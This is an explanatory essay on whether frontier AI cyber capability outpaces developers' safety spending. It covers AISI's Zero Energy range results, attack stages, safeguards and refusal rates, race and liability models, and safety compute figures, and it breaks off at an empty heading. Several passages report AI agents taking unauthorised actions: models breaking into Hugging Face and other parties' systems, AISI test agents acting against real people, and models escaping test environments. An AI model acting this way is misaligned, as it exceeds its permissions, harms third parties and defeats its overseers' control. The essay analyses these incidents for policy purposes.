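# Capability gains, safety investment and the misuse of frontier AI for cyberattacks

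## The argument and the terms it uses

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The paper reports that in every completed run, the two OpenAI models took control of AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI ran the tests with the models' protections against misuse switched off.

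Both Astra models are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers build such models for general capability, which is performance across many kinds of task, such as coding, reasoning, planning and using tools. A common complaint is that developers put more effort into general capability than into preventing misuse, which is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Cyberattacks are the best test of this complaint because hacking skill seems to rise along with the coding and planning skills that ordinary customers want.

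The argument behind the complaint has four premises:

1. Developers gain from general capability but bear only part of the cost of misuse, so they spend too little on preventing it.
2. Offensive cyber ability rises with general capability, whether or not anyone aims for it.
3. Attackers can get that ability and use it.
4. Safeguards, restricted access and better defence do not grow fast enough to offset it.

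Safeguards are measures, such as refusal training, filters and account monitoring, that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful requests. Restricted access means releasing a model, or some of its abilities, only to vetted users.

The danger would grow if offensive ability rose, attackers could obtain it and protection lagged. This would be true even if every developer paid in full for the harm its models did, because developers cannot buy safeguards that nobody has invented yet. The premise about incentives explains why the danger would persist, and it points to a remedy, which is a law that makes developers pay for damage. Such a law will change the conduct of a firm that spends too little on safeguards, but it will have much less effect on a firm that already spends all it can put to use.

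If a ransomware gang, criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment, used a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital, its patients and its insurer would bear most of the loss. The developer would lose one customer and perhaps some reputation. The law could shift more of that loss to the developer. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that one set of government plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". Her remark concerns one announcement in one country and doesn't address how much reputation and customers' demands already push developers to prevent misuse.

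Whether a developer can withhold offensive ability depends on where that ability comes from. If it develops along with coding and reasoning, the developer cannot remove it without making the product worse for everyone. If it comes mostly from training on security work, the developer could leave that training out or offer the resulting model only to vetted users. The success of two general-purpose models at Zero Energy is consistent with either explanation.

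Attackers can get this ability most easily from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so its developer can neither enforce safeguards nor withdraw access. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state agency for cyber defence, cites AISI reporting that such models trail the frontier by four to six months. He expects them to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI notes, in a passage that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that an attacker with this ability would still have to get into the target network and then evade its defenders or act before they could respond. AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much a model increases an attacker's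 success, speed or scale compared with working without it.

Attackers may not need anything very new, however. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects incidents to rise because AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a larger scale, not because it has created new kinds of attack. British ministers had written to businesses in similar terms in April 2026, describing a shift away from attacks by a small pool of highly skilled criminals, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. By December attackers had used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

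People who accept the pessimistic premise about protection and people who reject it can agree that safeguards improve and that defenders use the same models. They disagree about whether these gains keep up with what attackers gain over the same period, and each side has to show that its answer is right.

### Three meanings of "outpace"

People who say that capability outpaces safety can mean a gap in inputs, results or time. A gap in inputs is a difference in the money, staff and computing power devoted to capability and to safety. A gap in results is the difference between the harm attackers could do with the models and the harm that protection prevents. A gap in time occurs when new models arrive faster than defenders can protect against them.

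A developer might spend $1 billion on making its model more capable and $10 million on a filter for hacking requests. The gap in inputs is a hundred to one, but there is hardly any gap in results if the filter stops nearly every harmful request and attackers can find no comparable model elsewhere. If the developer instead spends $1 billion on the filter, but attackers discover a way of asking that always gets past it, the inputs are equal and the gap in results is wide. There is a gap in time if the filter works but engineers need four months to adapt it to each new model, while the developer finishes a new model every two months. This gap harms outsiders only if the developer releases each model without waiting for the filter.

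Zero Energy is a real case of a gap in time, in which testers fell behind the models. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the simulated network, and that the models solved it the first time it was used. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. No real company lost anything, and the case provides no evidence about budgets.

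Defenders can also benefit from the gap of four to six months before open-weight models catch up with stronger closed ones. During that time, software makers can use the closed models to repair their products, provided that safeguards keep attackers from using the same models. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly everyone else installs the repairs. According to Help Net Security, Haigh advises fixing vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

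Inputs are the easiest of these to count, at least where developers publish figures, which is why much of the public debate is about them. But harm depends on results, so an argument that danger is rising because budgets favor capabilities over safety also needs evidence that more safety spending would have prevented more harm.

### What a cyberattack consists of

Most attacks on a company or a ministry pass through some version of five stages: finding a vulnerability, developing an exploit, gaining entry, moving through the network and reaching the goal.

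A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do something they should not be able to do. One classic kind is a mistake in how a program handles memory, which lets a carefully chosen input spill into parts of memory it should not reach. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of such a flaw, for instance to crash the software or make it run the attacker's instructions. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI warns against conflating the skills of finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, since a model can get much better at one while improving less at the other. The two skills do support each other, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves time for attackers and for the engineers deciding what to repair.

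Gaining entry means getting initial access to the target's systems. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 traces 88% of incidents at large organisations to four routes: flaws in internet-facing applications, phishing (messages that trick staff into giving something away), misuse of valid accounts, and weaknesses in remote access services. Phishing and misuse of valid accounts can work without any software flaw, so Epoch AI's claim that an attacker needs both a vulnerability and an exploit is true of attacks on software but too strong for break-ins in general.

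The first machine an intruder reaches is seldom the most important one. The intruder then moves through the network, exploring it, collecting more passwords and permissions, and working towards more valuable machines while staying hidden. The goal may be to copy secrets, lock files for ransom or stop a service from running. Defenders can still stop the attack at this stage by noticing the intruder and disconnecting the affected machines.

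Because the stages form a chain, small gains at each one compound. If an attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of five independent stages, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 95% per stage, it succeeds about 77% of the time. These figures are only a rough illustration, since real stages are not independent and real attackers try again after a failure. But they help explain how steady improvement in separate skills can look like a sudden jump when a tester scores complete attacks.

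Testers have two main ways of measuring such skills. One is the capture-the-flag task, borrowed from competitions among human hackers, in which the model must exploit a flaw in a system to retrieve hidden data, called the "flag". Scoring is simple because the model either retrieves the flag or does not. Cybench, for example, contains 40 such tasks from four competitions. However, the model is told that there is something to find, and a single task rarely covers more than one or two stages of an attack.

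A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing whether a model can carry out a complete multi-step attack. The model is given a starting point and a goal, and testers record how many steps it completes or whether it reaches the end. Ranges are slower and more expensive to build than short challenges, but they test planning and recovery from mistakes as well as technical skill. The security company Irregular uses both short and long tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on scenarios that cover a whole attack. The two results are counted differently, because a short challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds in one of several tries.

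Even a range does not test everything. A set-up error let the Astra models start further inside Zero Energy than AISI had intended, so their success shows more about their ability to move through a network than their ability to break into one. The range also had no human defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh, who cautions that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

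### Misuse and unauthorised action

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. It differs from unauthorised action, in which the model goes beyond its instructions and may cause harm that nobody involved wanted. Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 were unauthorised actions. OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and had reached its production database. ITPro also reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached outside parties' systems.

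Research on misuse can itself lead to unauthorised action by models. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of whether models could help with cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents in that test (models working through a task with tools) had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see the full extent of what a misuser might obtain.

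Such incidents show what models can do outside a simulation and how well the organizations running them contain them. They do not show that criminals can obtain the same ability, so they should be counted separately from attacks in which a person deliberately used a model.

Both problems nevertheless draw on the same safety investment, meaning the money, staff, computing power and delay that a developer accepts to reduce harm from its models. They rest on the same skills, and some remedies work for both, such as close monitoring, which can catch a malicious customer or a straying agent. Other remedies address only one. Vetting customers is useless against an agent run by the developer's own test team, and a model that follows instructions perfectly is still dangerous in the hands of a thief unless something makes it refuse. A developer that responds to a run of escaped agents may therefore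 invest heavily in safety and reduce misuse very little. After the incidents of 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected, and warned against relying on detection after the event.

### Kinds of safety investment

Evaluation comes before most other safety work because a developer has to know what a model can do before deciding how to protect it. Evaluation results have consequences only when a rule is tied to them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities, sets a "Critical" level for cyber. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. While Astra was still unreleased,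 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

The second part of the effort goes into safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's own set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help. It also reports applying stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The failure rate on the test fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the test, and the result does not translate directly into a number of attacks prevented because a determined attacker can keep trying.

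Securing the model means guarding its parameters against theft. A thief who copies them can run the model without filters or monitoring, much as anyone can with an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Alignment research aims to produce models that do what their developers and users intend and stay within limits when nobody is checking. It is mainly relevant to unauthorised action. For Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model, and monitoring of everything a model does during a task, including its written reasoning.

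A developer that delays a release loses revenue and perhaps a lead over competitors, but these losses appear in no safety budget, so they are not counted when safety investment is measured by money and staff. ITPro reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, which amounts to asking for delay. Restricted access is a partial delay, since vetted users get the model while everyone else waits.

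Developers can also help defenders. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Others do similar work with the developers' models. ITPro reports that two British government pilot schemes used frontier AI to find and repair more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in official systems. Staff at AISI found and fixed several configuration errors in their own research platform during a two-week search. Such work can narrow a gap in results without adding to the developer's safety budget.

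## Why a developer might spend too little on preventing misuse

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the company that causes it. If a developer's model helps attackers break into a hospital's systems, the hospital's loss is an externality for the developer. Simple algebra is enough to work out how far such a developer would underspend on prevention, and whether the shortfall grows as its models become more capable. The numbers in the example are invented.

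Suppose misuse of a model would cause expected harm H if its developer did nothing. Spending x on prevention lowers the expected harm to H·exp(−kx), where exp is the exponential function and k measures how effective the spending is. Under this assumption, each further sum of the same size removes the same fraction of the remaining harm. The developer itself bears a share λ of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and a worse reputation. It chooses x to minimise its own total cost:

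x + λH·exp(−kx)

Another dollar of prevention is worth spending as long as it saves the developer more than a dollar. The saving from the next dollar is kλH·exp(−kx). Setting that equal to one gives the developer's best level of spending:

x* = ln(kλH)/k

As an example, suppose money is measured in units of $100 million, with H = 100 ($10 billion) and k = 1. A developer that bears all the harm spends about $460 million, and $100 million of expected harm remains. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm spends about $230 million, and $1 billion of expected harm remains. The second developer spends $230 million less, and expected harm is $900 million higher as a result.

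The potential harm H has no effect on how much harm remains. The developer stops spending when the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar. That dollar saves it kλ times the remaining harm, so the remaining harm is 1/(kλ). If a more capable model doubles H, the developer spends about $69 million more and brings the expected harm back to where it was. Rising capability alone therefore does not widen the gap between the careful developer and the careless one.

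| Case | Harm without prevention | Spending | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears all the harm | $10 billion | $460 million | $100 million |
| Developer bears a tenth | $10 billion | $230 million | $1 billion |
| Bears a tenth; potential harm doubles | $20 billion | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Bears a tenth; potential harm doubles but spending does not move | $20 billion | $230 million | $2 billion |
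| Bears a tenth; prevention is half as effective | $10 billion | $320 million | $2 billion |

The gap does widen if spending lags behind the potential harm, or if prevention becomes less effective. In the last row, the developer spends 40% more than before, but expected harm still doubles, so a growing safety budget is weak evidence that outsiders are safer. If prevention instead became twice as effective, the developer that bears a tenth of the harm would cut its spending to about $150 million, but expected harm would still fall to $500 million.

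All this assumes that λ stays the same as the potential harm grows, which is doubtful because a company cannot pay out more than it has. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a developer may give too little weight to catastrophic failures if it cannot lose more than it is able to pay. Suppose prevention works by making a single disaster less likely, and the developer can lose at most $1 billion. It will spend $230 million on prevention whether the disaster would cost $10 billion or $20 billion, so the expected harm is twice as high in the second case.

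The assumption that $69 million always buys another halving of the harm is also doubtful. Attackers adapt, so later halvings probably cost more than early ones. If expected harm instead falls as H/(1 + kx), the harm remaining at the developer's best level of spending is √(H/(kλ)), so quadrupling the potential harm doubles the remaining harm. The comforting result about rising capability therefore depends on how much safeguards improve with extra spending.

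When kλH is less than one, the developer spends nothing. An open-weight model comes close to this case because users can remove its filters, so k is near zero for money spent on them. Even a developer that bore all the harm would have no reason to pay for these filters. It could prevent misuse only by leaving dangerous skills out of the model or by not publishing it.

### What a race adds

Competition gives developers a separate reason to neglect safety, one that would remain even if λ were 1. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

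A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore undercuts the leader whenever

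s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader's safety level can be at most Δ/e, or 1 (complete safety) if Δ/e exceeds 1. With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and e = 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader takes more risk in the first case because its rival would take more risk to beat it, not because the leader is more reckless by nature.

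Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, as does giving teams more information about capabilities. Suppose there are two teams, e = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Under their formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. With five teams, the chances are 60%, 67% and 67% respectively. Information can raise the risk because a team that sees a close rival has the most to gain from cutting safety.

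Both findings have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that cut corners on safety. If capability also matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams lowers the danger because a weak team becomes less likely to win. Public information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity between teams is low.

The disaster in this model ruins everyone, including the team that caused it, whereas a ransomware attack on a hospital does not. To adapt the model to misuse, suppose a failure takes only a tenth of the winner's prize and nothing from the loser. A rival with e = 0.5 now prefers winning with no safety at all, which is worth 0.9, to losing, which is worth 0.5. It will therefore choose less safety than the leader whenever that lets it win, and the leader with a lead of 0.2 has to lower its safety from 0.4 to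 0.2 to stay ahead. A company has less to fear from rushing when others bear the harm, so the externality and the race reinforce each other.

People in a laboratory version of such a race did respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

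The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an analysis of 338 participants added afterwards, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. They also linked falling behind to unsafe play, but the statistical support for this link was weaker and varied with the specification. The effect of a rival's behaviour fits the race model, but it needs a fresh test because the researchers found it after their main hypotheses had failed. Participants also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how people treat harm to strangers.

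Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta before leaving to found a company, told ChinaTalk about a similar pressure. He said that staff who train and test models work under severe time pressure and are acutely aware of how their lab compares with the others, and he blamed this for weak security around training runs. His account comes from inside the field, but he said he could not speak directly to what had happened at other companies, and he was talking about models that escape their test environments, not about criminals who misuse them.

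Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the problem comes from the race and how much from the externality. In the model, three labs put a fixed share of their computing power into safety and divide the rest between research and customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, while the lab that arrives first is the most likely to win a commercial prize. Racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend that period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%.

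If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of that gap closes. The share depends on the order of removal because each motive makes the other worse, and it averages 65% over both orders. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25%, the share from removing the contest first falls to 69% and the average falls to 44%.

These percentages are less informative than they look. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research, so the calculation attributes to the contest whatever the other motives cannot explain. The 75% is a judgment from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also models a loss of control over AI rather than misuse, and counts only the labs' losses. Most of the losses from misuse fall on other people, so the externality probably accounts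 for a larger part of the problem than it does in Gan's figures.

### Liability, reputation and paying customers

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products. If they are right, developers underspend on AI safety because present institutions are inadequate, and better ones could correct this. In the algebra above, a law that raised λ from 0.1 to 1 would cut the expected harm by nine tenths.

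Liability is harder to apply to misuse than to a defective drug, because a criminal uses the product to harm the victim. A court would have to decide how much the model had helped the attacker, and how much blame belonged to a hospital that had left an old flaw unrepaired. Making the developer pay for everything would give the hospital less reason to repair such flaws, so the best value of λ may be below 1. AI as Normal Technology argues, in an essay from September 2026, that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. That proposal addresses unauthorised action, which is a simpler case because no criminal has intervened.

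Reputation and customer demand can also give a developer some reason to prevent misuse, even without the threat of a lawsuit. If buyers can tell how safe a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one, and a company that expects to deal with them for years will take care. Askell and colleagues describe this argument but give reasons to doubt that these incentives are enough. Few buyers can judge the safety of a complex model. They would learn more from its failures, but only after people had been hurt, many of whom would never have bought the product.

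Market pressure to invest in safety is even weaker for misuse, because the person misusing the model is one of the developer's customers. Honest customers want a model that is reliable in their own work. A filter against hacking does little for that, and it makes the product worse when it wrongly refuses a security engineer's request. Even a bank that fears AI-assisted attacks has little reason to prefer the developer with the best filter, since an attacker can use a different developer's model against it. Misuse damages a developer's reputation only when the public learns whose model the attackers used.

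AI as Normal Technology says that alignment has been pivotal to the commercial success of AI, so developers have a commercial reason to fund this kind of safety work. But the essay also says that neither alignment nor controls on what a model can access help against malicious users. Commercial pressure for alignment therefore does little to reduce misuse.

That essay says it was too confident to expect companies to take basic precautions to contain their own models. It gives the example of the break-in at Hugging Face, which it says known measures would have prevented. This counts against the idea that self-interest is enough, because the failure embarrassed OpenAI itself and the remedy already existed. But an organisation can neglect a cheap precaution through haste or bad management as well as weak incentives, and making it pay for damage would not immediately fix bad management.

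Companies also consist of people who care about what their products do. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, treat developers as pure profit-seekers to study a worst case, but say they do not find the assumption plausible. They add that it can become self-fulfilling if people in the industry come to believe it.

Being first may also not be worth much. A company that follows can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and know more about the rules it will have to obey. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model when firms deploy AI and find that a first-mover advantage can make them release too early, but that they may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiment. Competition can cause harmful haste even if the firms would have chosen the right date by acting together. The race argument is therefore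 only as strong as the advantage of being first, which differs between products. A developer gains a less lasting lead from a model that customers can easily replace than from one they have built into their business.

### When developers can hold back together

If every developer would prefer a slower and safer market but none will slow down alone, they have a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies to solve one:

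- They trust each other.
- They all gain a lot from cooperating.
- A company that cooperates loses little if the others do not.
- A company that breaks ranks gains little.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

By these standards, agreements about misuse should be easier to reach on sharing warnings than on delaying releases. A developer that warns its competitors about a criminal's account loses almost nothing if they don't share warnings in return, while one that delays a model for four months may lose customers to a rival that releases on time. The fifth condition is only weakly met in both cases, because ordinary cybercrime hurts the victims much more than it hurts the developers.

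Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit will slow down without any government rule. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, so they grow at α − β when both firms race side by side. Keeping pace with safety knowledge slows that growth to g(α − β) but carries no risk. Both firms would do better by keeping pace if the risk from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

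Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and that safety advances at 60% of capability's top speed. If the firms develop capability only as fast as safety, profits grow by 6% a year, and the firms should prefer this restraint if racing carries a risk of ruin above 4% a year. They may still fail to achieve it. When the risk is low, only racing can last. When the risk is intermediate, either course can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, only restraint can last. Faster progress on safety favours restraint, but the firms still race under some conditions even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

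In these calculations, risk means risk to the firms' own profits. Misuse that costs hospitals and ministries billions but leaves every developer in business therefore counts as low risk, and when risk is low, the firms race. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took losses to society into account. Liability for misuse could have this effect by making firms bear some of the public's losses.

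Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible because information plays a different role in each model. In the older model, teams learn how close the race is and make one choice, while in the newer one they watch each other over time and can respond when somebody speeds up. Real developers can also watch and respond to each other over time, so the case for openness about internal progress is stronger than the older result implies.

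Theorists agree less about what one company can achieve by holding back. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. If one company can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Gan finds that rivals only partly match such caution, so restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them, and that their response depends on the size of the prize. A pledge that competitors doubt, or that a company can break with little consequence, will presumably do less than either model predicts.

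Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when there are enough firms, they will race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The researchers suggest that this may be why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while still investing billions. A common rule would relieve them of pressure that they cannot escape alone, so their requests for one may be sincere. The explanation fits an existential disaster much better than it fits cybercrime, because a developer can mostly avoid harm from a cyberattack if it isn't the target.

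Some remedies for a race would make misuse worse. In Gan's model, labs slow down to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can then get ahead. But this would also inform attackers and the people who build models for them. A rule on the speed of research avoids this problem, but the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 contains no such rule.

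### Cheaper computing power and total risk

Governments can also try to change what safety work costs developers. A developer uses the same chips to serve customers, improve its models and make them safer, so extra safety work leaves fewer chips for work that earns money now or will later. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan compares taking those chips from customers with taking them from capability research. Taking them from research delays new models and gives safety knowledge time to build up, while taking them from customers leaves release dates unchanged. Which option harms customers less depends on how much of the computing power the developer could use to serve them once its research was finished. The x in the simple algebra should therefore include lost sales and lost time.

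Making chips cheaper for everyone would lower this cost, but it would also make capability cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out when the first effect is larger. In their model, performance p grows with the computing power X_p that a developer devotes to it, and safety s grows with X_s but may fall as performance rises:

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

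A and B are constants, α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder a better model is to make safe. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). It improves only if θ is smaller than α/β. For example, if α = β = 0.5 and the developer doubles both kinds of spending, safety improves by about 19% when θ = 0.5 but falls by about 29% when θ = 2.

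Cheaper computing power therefore lowers total risk if protection scales well, and raises it if better models are much harder to protect. The authors reached their result for competing developers by computing equilibria for particular settings, and they acknowledge that researchers knew much less about how safety responds to computing power than about how performance does. They also describe products, such as self-driving cars, for which θ is small or negative because buyers will accept only a safe product. Protection against hacking requests is unlikely to be such a case, for the reason given earlier about customers. The skills that make a model better at repairing software may also make its misuse harder to prevent.

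A small subsidy for one developer can reduce safety by tightening the race, but one large enough to put the others out of contention can let that developer win and still maintain a high level of safety. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes matters worse.

The effect of subsidies also depends on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always speeds up development, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. When there are few firms, they can use the extra resources for safety as well as speed, but when there are many, competition leads them to spend the resources on the race. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those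 that remain, though this policy would have to overcome the usual objections to protecting a few large companies from competition.

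## What developers have spent, promised and changed

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received that share. Quartz, drawing on the same reporting, reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and disbanded it in May 2024, after both of its heads resigned. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

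Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its computing power would have shrunk. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing power triples every year. At that rate, a fifth of one year's total is about 7% of the next year's and about 2% of the total a year later. The team worked on loss of control, not misuse, so its treatment is weak evidence of how much OpenAI spent on stopping hackers. It is better evidence that a public promise of a specific amount did not bind the company.

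More recently, Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6% to 12% for safety monitoring. EconoTimes assigns the 12% to research that AI systems do themselves, so the top of Ghaffary's range may belong to a different category, and 6% is the more reliable figure.

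By You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If all of the quarter's spending had gone to research and the July week was typical, safety's 6% share would have been about $600 million. The true sum must be lower because the same budget also pays for serving customers. If research took half of it, safety would have received about $300 million.

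That is still a lot of money, and a constant share of a budget that quadruples every year also quadruples. In the simple model of misuse costs, a steady 6% could be more than enough, or far too little if attackers adapt faster than filters improve.

Staff numbers are a weaker measure. Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers, including the cofounder John Schulman, who left OpenAI after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Sutskever and Leike had led the Superalignment team, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A list of departures leaves out new recruits, and a researcher who moves to a rival may continue the same work there. A count of safety researchers also omits the engineers who do much of the work against misuse by running filters and closing criminals' accounts.

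Safety's share of published AI papers does not reliably measure developers' investment in safety, because it includes much university work that no developer paid for and omits work that developers keep secret so that attackers cannot learn from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that work on responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. Its category of responsible AI includes privacy and other legal concerns, so the conclusion does not show whether misuse prevention is lagging.

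### Why no common accounts exist

The percentages that developers publish are shares of different totals. OpenAI's 20% in 2023 was a share of the computing power it held at the time, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of one week's research computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the inference it monitors, inference being the running of a trained model. OpenAI could meet that figure exactly while monitoring only a small part of its work.

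Developers would also have to agree on what counts as safety. Alignment research makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Hacking tests measure how dangerous a model is, but researchers also use them to check whether their latest training method worked. Guarding a model's parameters against theft protects both the public and the company's trade secrets. An accountant could record each of these as safety spending or as ordinary business spending, and a developer facing criticism has an obvious reason to choose safety.

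*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip hours used by every computing job and label each job by its purpose. Each company would then publish the share of chip hours that went to improving capabilities. In their illustration, this share is 66% when companies race and 20% when they have agreed to slow down. They argue that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

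An error of that size hardly matters for checking whether a company has gone from 66% to 20%, but it would be as large as Anthropic's entire reported safety share. The proposal also separates capability research only from everything else, which includes serving customers, so it would reveal a slowdown but not how much a company spends on preventing misuse.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's figures as a possible model for the industry and says that external evaluators embedded in the company will verify such metrics. Until they do, Anthropic decides what to count and which week to report.

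### Grades in place of budgets

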